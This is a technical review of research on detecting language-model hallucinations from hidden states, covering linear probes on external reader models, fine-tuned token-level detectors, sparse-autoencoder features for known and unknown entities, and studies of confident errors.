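*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses an unmodified Gemma 2 model to read text from closed models. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote one sentence in each of 2,000 news summaries, either keeping to the article or adding an invented detail. For a harder set called ContraTales, o4-mini wrote endings to short stories, and some of these endings contradict the beginning. In one, a character who has been bald for years goes for a haircut. O'Neill and colleagues ran the source and the text through Gemma 2 and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop, so the probe scores the last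 sentence rather than individual tokens.

On the two news collections, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99, 5 to 8 points higher than Lookback Lens, the attention-based detector that Itkin also used. Its score dropped little when it was trained on one news collection and tested on the other, while the score of a detector based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. Even with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, the F1 score was 0.78 on one of the news sets. But O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be too high because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the errors on request. CH-Wang and colleagues' results show that probes can do far better on such errors than on natural ones.

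Results on ContraTales are less encouraging. Gemma 2 9B had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.75 in different experiments, and the 27B version reached 0.84. If half of the endings are contradictory, flagging every ending would give an F1 of 0.67, which is only slightly below the 9B model's scores and about the same as the 0.66 from word overlap.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained the readers to predict 1,000 correct ContraTales endings, without any examples of errors, and fitted new probes. With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, the F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.89. They describe the test examples as unseen, but if half of the 2,000 examples in ContraTales are correct, the readers had already trained on every correct ending, including those in the test. A probe could then do well by detecting which endings the reader had trained on. Repeating the experiment with newly written stories would rule this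 out.

The probe's direction also seems to measure repetition. O'Neill and colleagues applied the probe to a million passages of ordinary text and found that the lowest scores consistently went to repetitive passages. They also added the direction to Gemma 2 2B's hidden states at the start of 128 news summaries. With a strong push towards "hallucinated", 86% of the summaries contained a hallucination and fewer than 5% repeated themselves. With an equally strong push the other way, 35% contained a hallucination and 84% repeated themselves. Repeating the source usually doesn't introduce a hallucination into a summary, so a detector of repetition can do well on summaries. O'Neill and colleagues did not test their probe on answers from memory, where the model has no source to repeat.

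A larger reader is not always better at detecting hallucinations when a source document is available. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) compared seven open-weight readers on text from several model families. Their detector uses 18 features of the reader's internal activity, such as how much attention goes to the source and how the predicted next token changes from layer to layer. The largest reader had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the AUCs of all seven were within 2.3 percentage points of each other. On RAGTruth, a Llama reader with 3 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion.

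This appears to contradict Obeso and colleagues' finding that larger readers do better. A plausible explanation is that the tasks differ. A reader needs little knowledge to check whether a passage mentions a date, but it must have learned the date to judge it without a passage. ContraTales falls in between, because the story contains all the necessary information but the reader has to draw an inference from it, and the larger reader did better on it.

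### Small readers and the start of an error

Gupta and Buscaldi used separate models as readers to find the first token of each hallucinated span. On text from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, other small models were better readers than SmolLM2 itself. With the MLP, F1 was 0.35 using SmolLM2's own hidden states, 0.39 using Qwen 1.5B's, 0.45 using Gemma 4 E2B's and 0.48 using Gemma 2 2B's. Replacing SmolLM2 with Gemma 2 as the reader also raised the area under the precision-recall curve for Ogasa and Arase's attention-based detector from 0.371 to 0.407.

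The other readers are more capable than SmolLM2, so these results could simply reflect the quality of the reader. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore reversed the roles and had SmolLM2 read RAGTruth answers by Mistral 7B. The table compares it with Mistral reading its own text, and adds the F1 scores for Gemma 2 2B, another reader smaller than Mistral:

| Classifier | Precision-recall area, Mistral | Precision-recall area, SmolLM2 | F1, Mistral | F1, SmolLM2 | F1, Gemma 2 |
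|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Gupta and Buscaldi emphasise the area under the precision-recall curve, on which SmolLM2 does better than Mistral with all three classifiers that use a CRF. SmolLM2's best area is 0.242 and Mistral's is 0.221. But SmolLM2 never does better than Mistral by F1. The test set has only 57 span beginnings, and each result comes from one training run, so a lead of 0.021 could easily disappear in another run. The smaller reader seems to have done about as well as the generator.

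With the BiLSTM, Gemma 2 found about 26 of the 57 beginnings, compared with 14 for Mistral, at a slightly higher precision. This is somewhat stronger evidence for using an outside model to read the text, but a different classifier can undo the gain. With BERT and a CRF, Gemma 2 flagged only one token, which gave it a precision of 1.00.

Mistral's own hidden states may also contain more signal about hallucinations than this comparison suggests. Every reader supplied ten activation modules, and Gupta and Buscaldi suspect that ten capture less of the signal in Mistral's 32 layers than in a smaller model. The selection rule may also have missed better modules. The RAGTruth answers come with source documents, which favours a reader with less factual knowledge than the generator. The experiment therefore can't show that a 1.7-billion-parameter model would do as well as Mistral in judging factual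 claims that Mistral wrote without source documents.

### Fine-tuning the reader

Adapters on a separate reader model can't affect the answer, so a developer can change the reader as much as the task requires and doesn't need KL regularisation.

Min and colleagues take this approach with TokenHD. They fine-tune Qwen3 models of four sizes to output a score for every token of a finished solution, using labels merged from several critics. TokenHD needs the same access as a probe on a separate reader, namely the text and an open model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions for both training and testing. The table gives results on Math-500, on a scale from 0 to 100:

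| Qwen3 model | F1 on incorrect solutions, before training | F1 on incorrect solutions, TokenHD | Unmarked tokens in correct solutions, TokenHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.9 | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| 1.7B | 24.0 | 64.4 | 98.1% |
| 4B | 42.2 | 64.6 | 98.1% |
| 8B | 49.5 | 64.6 | 98.7% |

Training raises all four models to almost the same F1 score. The smallest scores higher than QwQ-32B, one of the critics that labelled its training data, but none reaches o4-mini's 71.4. Using a larger model mainly reduces false alarms. In a correct solution of 400 tokens, the 0.6B detector would wrongly mark about 21 tokens and the 8B detector about 5. The 8B detector also beats a 72B model that scores solutions step by step.

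The effect of changing the generator varied widely by model. Min and colleagues report that the 8B detector still worked well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B, but its F1 score fell to 41.4 on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding text from Gemini and examples of code to the training data raised that score only to 42.5. The same additions raised the F1 score on Gemini's programming solutions in the CodeElo benchmark from 22.4 to 68.2, with somewhat more false alarms.

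Gemini's mathematical errors may be harder for an 8-billion-parameter model to recognise. This is a likelier explanation than unfamiliar writing alone, because training the detector on that writing should then have helped more. The errors may also take up fewer tokens, which would lower F1 even if the detector ranked tokens equally well.

Min and colleagues also tried to cover new generators without retraining on everything. They trained separate detectors for different kinds of text and merged their weights, which worked reasonably well on code but poorly on mathematics. A detector made by averaging the weights wrongly marked 39% of tokens in Gemini's correct mathematical solutions.

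It is unclear how TokenHD compares with a LoRA probe at detecting fabricated facts. A mathematical solution contains most of the information needed to check it, so a small model can learn where to look for mistakes. Fine-tuning on labelled biographies may similarly teach a model what invented details tend to look like, but it can't teach it the birth year of everyone another model might write about.

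### When the generator knows more than the reader

A simple model shows how much a lack of knowledge could matter. Suppose a reader recognises a share k of the true details in a text and gives them low scores. The remaining true details look as unfamiliar to it as the fabricated ones, and all of these get the same high score. A fabricated detail then outscores a true one with probability k and ties with it otherwise, so

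AUC = k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

To keep false positives at 10%, an operator could flag only some of the unfamiliar details, chosen at random. The recall would be 0.1/(1 − k), capped at 100%.

| True details the reader recognises | AUC | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.90 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.80 | 25% |

A fairly small gap in knowledge can therefore greatly reduce recall while the AUC remains fairly high. A real probe can also use other signs of fabrication, so its recall may not fall as much.

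Better generators also make the problem worse by fabricating less. If 100 of 1,000 entities are fabricated and the reader recognises 90% of the true ones, flagging every unfamiliar entity produces 100 correct flags and 90 false ones. If a better generator fabricates only 20 of 1,000 entities but writes about more obscure subjects, so that the reader recognises just 70% of the true ones, the same rule produces 20 correct flags and 294 false ones.

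A generator with a later training cutoff than the reader causes the same problem, even if it is no larger. If the reader's training data ends in 2023, it doesn't include the winner of a 2025 election, so a probe may flag the correct name as a hallucination. If the closed model returns the pages it used, an operator can add them to the reader's prompt. The task then becomes checking the answer against a source, and a probe trained on world facts may not be well suited to that.

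Differences in what the two models have learned can also help. If a closed model has learned a wrong date and repeats it with confidence, its own hidden states may show no sign of the error, but a reader that has learned the right date could expose it. How often this happens depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Models trained on much of the same web text probably share many misconceptions, and a second reader from another model family would help little with those.

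The tests on closed models described here do not measure any of this for facts written from memory, because the errors from GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini were deliberate and Min and colleagues tested mathematics and code. A direct test would be to label long answers from a current closed model and score them with readers of several sizes. Researchers could then ask each reader about the true details it had wrongly flagged. If readers are limited by their knowledge, they should answer most of those questions incorrectly, and larger readers should wrongly flag fewer true details.

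## How models represent whether they know an entity

Researchers train probes on labelled errors to find whatever in the hidden states correlates with them. Other researchers have looked for internal signals that affect whether a model answers or declines a question about a named person or thing, and have found them in several models. However, these signals mostly track whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without having learned the requested fact.

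### Splitting a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because a model represents far more properties than it has numbers to store them in. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) behind detectors such as *HalluSAE* deal with this by rewriting each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a list of numbers as long as x, and b is a constant. The activation a measures how strongly a feature is present. The SAE computes it as a weighted sum of x plus a constant and, in the version used for Google's Gemma 2 models, sets it to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Training minimises

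loss = (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (number of active features)

so the SAE has to describe each hidden state accurately with as few features as possible. It needs no labels. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is active. The features can also help explain how a model decides whether to answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for ones that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

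They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name. A feature's score for detecting known names was the share of known names on which it was active, minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. For detecting unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. To find a general feature of each kind, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A feature scoring 0.9 on films but 0.1 on cities would rank below one scoring 0.5 on all four types.

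The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
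| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features tend to distinguish known from unknown entities correctly, but the unknown-entity feature misses between 24% and 47% of songs the models can't have learned about. Some of these titles may be familiar to the models because older songs share them.

A simpler explanation is that the features only measure how predictable the tokens of a name are. Ferrando and colleagues reject it because the correlation between a feature's activation and the token's probability was at most 0.067. This is a weak test for a feature that is rarely active. If a feature is simply on or off, and on for a share q of tokens, then

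correlation = (difference in mean probability / standard deviation) × √(q(1 − q))

The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens, so even if predictability differed by one standard deviation between those tokens and the rest, the correlation would be only 0.077. The measured correlation of 0.067 is therefore compatible with a large difference. The unknown-entity feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, so predictability is a less likely explanation for that feature.

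### What steering adds

A feature that differs between known and unknown names could still be a by-product, for example of unusual spelling, with no influence on what the model writes. An intervention tests this by keeping the question the same and changing only the feature. If the answer changes, some later computation must respond to the change. Steering, the most common intervention, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state:

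new x = x + αd

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message, with α set to about twice the norm of the hidden state. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could cause a hallucination. For example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when the feature was added.

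In another test, Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. They also steered with ten random features to check that the effect did not come only from the size of the change to the hidden states. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

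Steering also affected how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in the later layers copy information from a name to where the answer will appear. One in Gemma 2 2B extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors" from the hidden state for Kawhi Leonard, who played for both teams. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for familiar names, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. Recognition may therefore influence which facts the model retrieves as well as whether it answers.

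The SAEs were trained on activations from the base model, which had not been trained to chat or decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused a signal the base model already had.

### A default to decline

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's feed-forward modules with a more interpretable network called a cross-layer transcoder. This network also uses sparse features, but it learns to imitate the modules' output. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features strengthen or suppress one another for a given prompt.

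When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology for having no record of him. The graph for the start of that apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. This group turns on in response to features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so Haiku seems to decline by default. An unfamiliar name activates the group more strongly. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

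Interventions supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to name a paper. Haiku had also declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

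Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose every question starts with a score of 1.0 for declining, an unfamiliar name adds 0.5, recognition subtracts up to 1.5, and the model declines if the total is above 0.5. A question about Batkin scores 1.5, so the model declines, while one about Jordan scores −0.5, so it answers. If recognizing a moderately famous name subtracts 0.7, the score is 0.3, and the model answers whether or not it has learned the answer.

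This account is based on a few prompts, and some results did not fit it. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, which suggests that the graphs capture only part of the mechanism.

### Models that answer by default

Other models seem to have the opposite default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about things after its training cutoff, and answered 402 wrongly. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and that a question about a recent year triggers the refusal. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it did not get right, which is closer to Haiku's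 behaviour.

Kazei also used an SAE to look for the cause. The SAE describes each of Qwen's hidden states with 50 of 32,768 features. One feature was active just before every refusal and corresponded to the word "As", the start of Qwen's usual phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers. One may still exist, because the SAE captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

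Adding the "As" feature made a refusal opening the most likely first token on all 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, but only about a third of the full responses were refusals. The others began like a refusal and then gave an answer. Forcing Qwen to begin with the same words, without editing its hidden states, had the same result. The intervention therefore seems to control the opening words, and the rest of the response follows from them.

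This also matters for other steering results. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have counted a response as a refusal even if it opened with such a phrase and then gave an answer.

### A familiar name and a wrong answer

The Karpathy example raises the question of how often a model recognises a name but still gets the facts wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both recognition and accuracy on the same names in Bielik, a family of Polish open models. The names covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Before the model wrote anything, a linear probe distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.99 at every model size. Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, but a simpler measure of how concentrated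 the model's activity was also separated famous names from obscure real ones, with AUCs of at least 0.96.

Accuracy was a different matter. Each model answered "Who is…?" five times for each of the 42 famous athletes, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers:

| Model | Athletes with all five answers correct, strict grading | Athletes answered correctly, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
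| Bielik 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| Bielik Minitron 7B | 10 | 24 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 | 33 |

Strict grading also penalised answers cut off by the length limit, so it somewhat overstates the errors. Even under lenient grading, the smallest model recognised almost all of these athletes but described only 6 of them correctly. A typical error was to credit a real footballer with a title he had never won. These errors were much harder to detect than invented names. The best probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but results varied widely with the model and the grading threshold, and one probe did worse than its chance benchmark.

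The models also made almost no use of the signal. They gave two refusals and one hedged answer out of 2,520 answers about athletes, of which 840 were about people who don't exist. A model can therefore distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names internally without having learned to decline questions about the unfamiliar ones.

Some researchers have tried to detect whether a model knows a specific fact, rather than only whether it knows the entity. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.732. The feature is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) labels individual facts, rather than names, as known or forgotten, so the same footballer can have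 both known and forgotten facts.

### Does the model use these features?

Steering a feature can change a model's behaviour even if the feature doesn't normally affect it, especially when the added vector is twice as long as the hidden state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the features that Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B normally affect the model's behaviour.

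Che and Li first reproduced the original result. When they steered with the unknown-entity feature, the model declined or expressed uncertainty on 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. A language model judged the full responses here, so the effect doesn't depend on matching stock phrases. They then changed the feature at only the name's last token. Setting it to a high value that still occurs naturally raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Setting it to the much higher value that steering produces raised the share by 12 points. Most of the 46-point effect therefore seems to require changing the later tokens of the prompt as well.

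In a second test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the feature's value between them. "Installing" gives the known-entity question the value from the unknown-entity question, and "removing" does the reverse. The table shows how much of the natural difference in declining to answer each swap reproduced or eliminated. A known–unknown direction is the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names.

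| What they exchanged | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the single features had an effect clearly different from zero. In Gemma, the natural difference was 41 of 148 pairs, and installing the unknown-entity feature accounted for about five of them. The directions had larger effects, but neither direction did well in both tests. In Llama, installing the direction was almost enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it changed little, possibly because the model carries the same information elsewhere and doesn't need this copy.

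A third experiment compared questions using an entity's common name with questions using a rare alias. The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The hidden state at the name therefore contains the information that produces the gain, but the known-entity feature carries little of it. A linear probe reads the whole hidden state, so this feature's failure to recover the gain is not evidence against probes.

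Che and Li also cite two follow-ups from 2026 with less encouraging results. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects an invented entity can differ from the one that steers refusal. In Vicentino's replication on Qwen, steering one feature did not improve calibration, and removing several features increased hallucination.

### From a named subject to an invented detail

In nearly all of these experiments, the user supplies a name in a short question and the model either answers or declines. In a long answer, the model supplies most of the names itself. If it invents a person, an unknown-entity feature might become active at the last token of the name, which would make it a natural signal of fabrication. The answer about *Riley v. California* shows where that signal would probably work and where it would not:

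| Detail | Correct? | Probably familiar to the model? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | yes | yes | correctly left alone |
| Jonathan M. Madero | no | no | correctly flagged |
| BlackBerry Curve 8330 | no support found | yes, a real phone | missed |
| A little-known witness, named correctly (invented example) | yes | no | false alarm |

Dates and figures are also a problem because they are neither familiar nor unfamiliar entities. Whether "April 13, 2010" is right depends on the event it describes. The default to decline may also help less in the middle of an answer, because a model that has already written "the victim, identified as" can't easily switch to a refusal.

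Brzezinka describes the work of Obeso and colleagues as extending the familiarity signal to long text. That work shares researchers with the work of Ferrando and colleagues, who identified the known- and unknown-entity features, but Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labelled fabrications, not on those features. None of the studies described here measures how well the features detect fabricated spans in a long answer. Such a test could use the features Ferrando and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B and the thousands of labelled answers from the same model that Obeso and colleagues published. Scoring each span by the highest activation of the unknown-entity feature would give an AUC to compare directly with the linear probe's 0.854 on LongFact.

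## Self-knowledge or surface cues: what the probe detects

Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B has an AUC of 0.867 on LongFact answers, but that number doesn't show what the probe responds to. It may respond to features for familiar and unfamiliar names, or to something else. What a probe responds to determines which errors it will miss.

Take "Jonathan M. Madero", the name Llama-3.1-8B invented for the victim in the *Riley* case. If a probe gives this name a high score, there are three possible reasons:

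- Failed recall. The model found no name for the victim and guessed, and its hidden states contain traces of the failed search. This is what people usually mean when they say that a model knows what it doesn't know.
- A reader's judgement. A model that has learned enough about the case can tell that the name doesn't fit, whoever wrote it.
- Surface cues. A rare full name with a middle initial, surrounded by exact dates and product numbers, is the kind of text that is often wrong. A probe could learn this without any information about the case.

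These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Situation | Failed recall | Reader's judgement | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model wrote the text | much less accurate | about as accurate if the reader knows as much | about as accurate |
| The reader knows more than the generator | no benefit | more accurate | little change |
| The generator confidently recalls a false fact | missed | caught if the reader has learned the right fact | caught only if the detail looks typical of errors |
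| A detail is correct but rare | not flagged if the generator knows it | not flagged if the reader knows it | flagged |

A probe could detect failed recall without any record that the model guessed, because the model's hidden states are the same whether it generates a text or processes that text as input. The signal would come from the attempt to recall the fact rather than from the name that follows. If the model hasn't learned the victim's name, the probe should therefore give a high score to any name in that position, including the correct one.

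### Right answers that a model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues looked for cases where the hidden states indicate the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. They sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral 7B and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. On trivia, this made little difference when the model was usually right, but it raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points when the model usually gave a wrong answer, gave right and wrong answers about equally often, or gave many different answers.

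The difficulty of the question can't explain this result, because all 30 candidates answer the same question. But part of the gain may come from the selection rule. If a model gives the same wrong answer 24 times and the right one 6 times, a randomly chosen sample is right 20% of the time, and a majority vote is always wrong. A probe that gave each distinct answer an arbitrary but fixed score would be right half the time, because it would effectively choose between two candidates instead of 30. This effect can't explain a large gain on questions with more than ten different answers, where such a probe would be right less than 10% of the time. A random choice among the distinct answers would be a fairer baseline.

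*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) measured the mismatch more formally. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one and defines the model's knowledge of that question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, which is the AUC within that question. Suppose a question has two correct wordings and three wrong answers, which make six pairs. If token probabilities rank the correct answer higher in four pairs, external knowledge is 0.67. If a score from the hidden states does so in all six, internal knowledge is 1.00, a relative gap of 50%. Across three open-weight models, the average gap was 40%. In some cases, a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but never produced it in 1,000 samples.

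These results show that hidden states contain information about correctness that the model doesn't fully use when it answers. They support the reader explanation more than the failed-recall explanation. If a model never generates the right answer, someone else has to supply it before the hidden states can be scored, so the scores come from the model processing text it was given. Also, if the probe detected only failed recall, right and wrong answers to the same question would get similar scores.

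Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues suggests where this judgement is weak. They sorted trivia questions by the pattern of the 30 answers and trained probes to tell each pattern from all the others. The table shows the range of AUCs over four Mistral and Llama models:

| Pattern in the 30 answers | AUC |
|---|---|
| Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
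| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

The hidden states make it fairly easy to recognise when a model has no settled answer, but they are much less helpful for recognising when a settled answer is wrong.

Neither experiment requires the model to be able to report on its own hidden states, and the evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's hidden states and test whether the model detects it. He concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent success. This may partly explain why asking a model about its own long answers works much less well than probing it.

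### False facts recalled like true ones

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested more directly whether probes respond to recall or to truth. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about facts from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might continue with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often occur together in its training data. For an obscure person, it might name a city with no particular connection to them.

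To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if the name makes no difference and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the probability of "Chicago" falls from 80% to 30% and the only alternative rises from 20% to 70%, the divergence is 0.13. Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

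They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. Three of the scores below come from internal states: the hidden states of the name, the attention paid to it, and the hidden state at the last token, where the model computes its answer. The other two are the answer's token probability and the popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table gives AUCs:

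| Score | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

On unassociated errors, page views alone reach 0.87 for Llama, without any access to the model, and the best probe adds only 0.06. Much of what looks like self-knowledge could therefore reflect how obscure the subject is. But a model also has fewer facts to recall about an obscure person, so the probe may be detecting that lack of knowledge rather than popularity itself.

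On associated errors, popularity predicts correctness no better than guessing, so this comparison is close to a test in which correct and incorrect answers have equally popular subjects. The best probe loses most of its accuracy here but still reaches 0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral, so popularity doesn't explain all of the signal.

Associated errors also resembled correct answers in other measurements. By layer 25 of Llama, the hidden states within each of these two groups had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 within the group of unassociated errors. In a two-dimensional plot, the unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while the associated errors overlapped with the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

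Some of this similarity follows from the definition, because Cheang and colleagues classified errors by how strongly they depend on the name. They acknowledge this for attention. As separate evidence, they corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, and found that these states also mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers.

The last token also comes before the answer, which is a more important limitation. Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best at the answer itself, where a model that has learned both "Chicago" and "Honolulu" might detect the conflict. Cheang and colleagues' experiment therefore tests failed recall well but the reader explanation poorly. The experiment also used only short prompts with one fact each.

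The proportion of errors that are associated depends on how popular the subject is. For the least popular subjects, Llama answered 5% of the prompts correctly, made associated errors on 1% and unassociated errors on 94%. For the most popular subjects, it answered 52% correctly, made associated errors on 14% and unassociated errors on 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects but 29% on the most popular. A probe that does well on biographies of obscure people may miss a much larger share of the errors in answers about famous people.

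### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can also give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) examines facts that a model states correctly for one prompt and incorrectly for another. If failed recall leaves a trace, the model's uncertainty might reveal such errors.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that this often doesn't work. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly over several attempts, then asked them again with a different introduction. In one version, the user was a child with a school project. In the other, two students were taking a test, and the text contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes. They kept the questions that the model now answered wrongly and measured its certainty by token probability, the gap between the two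 most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

They set a threshold for each measure that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain, depending on the model and measure. With base Mistral 7B and the child's prompt, about 20% of the errors had a token probability of at least 0.5. With the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B gave its wrong answers with as much certainty as Gemma 2 9B, or slightly more.

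Scores of right and wrong answers overlap under any imperfect measure, so the range of 10% to 40% doesn't by itself show that these errors are of a special kind. For example, if the two sets of scores follow normal distributions whose means are 1.8 standard deviations apart (an AUC of 0.90), the best threshold still leaves 18% of the wrong answers on the certain side.

Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors with both introductions. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of questions with confident errors in both settings by the number with confident errors in either. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27% when confidence was measured by token probability, compared with 4% for random groups of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy it was 17%, compared with 3%. Confident errors thus depend at least partly on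 the question. One possible reason is that the model strongly associates the question with a particular wrong answer, as in the errors that Cheang and colleagues called associated.

*HACK* points out that earlier work on confident errors may have mixed these cases with ones where the model lacks the right answer. The distinction matters for a probe because the model can use the right fact to recognise an error only if it has that fact. When it does, the hidden states might reveal the conflict between that fact and the answer, even though the output probabilities suggest confidence. Simhi and colleagues tested measures of certainty, not linear probes, so their results don't show how often this happens.

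### Reading another model's errors

Probes work almost as well on text from other models as on text from their own model, and Obeso and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect general features of factuality. But models learn from much of the same text, so two models can fail to recall the same facts. A probe that responded only to its own model's failed recall could therefore still transfer to some extent.

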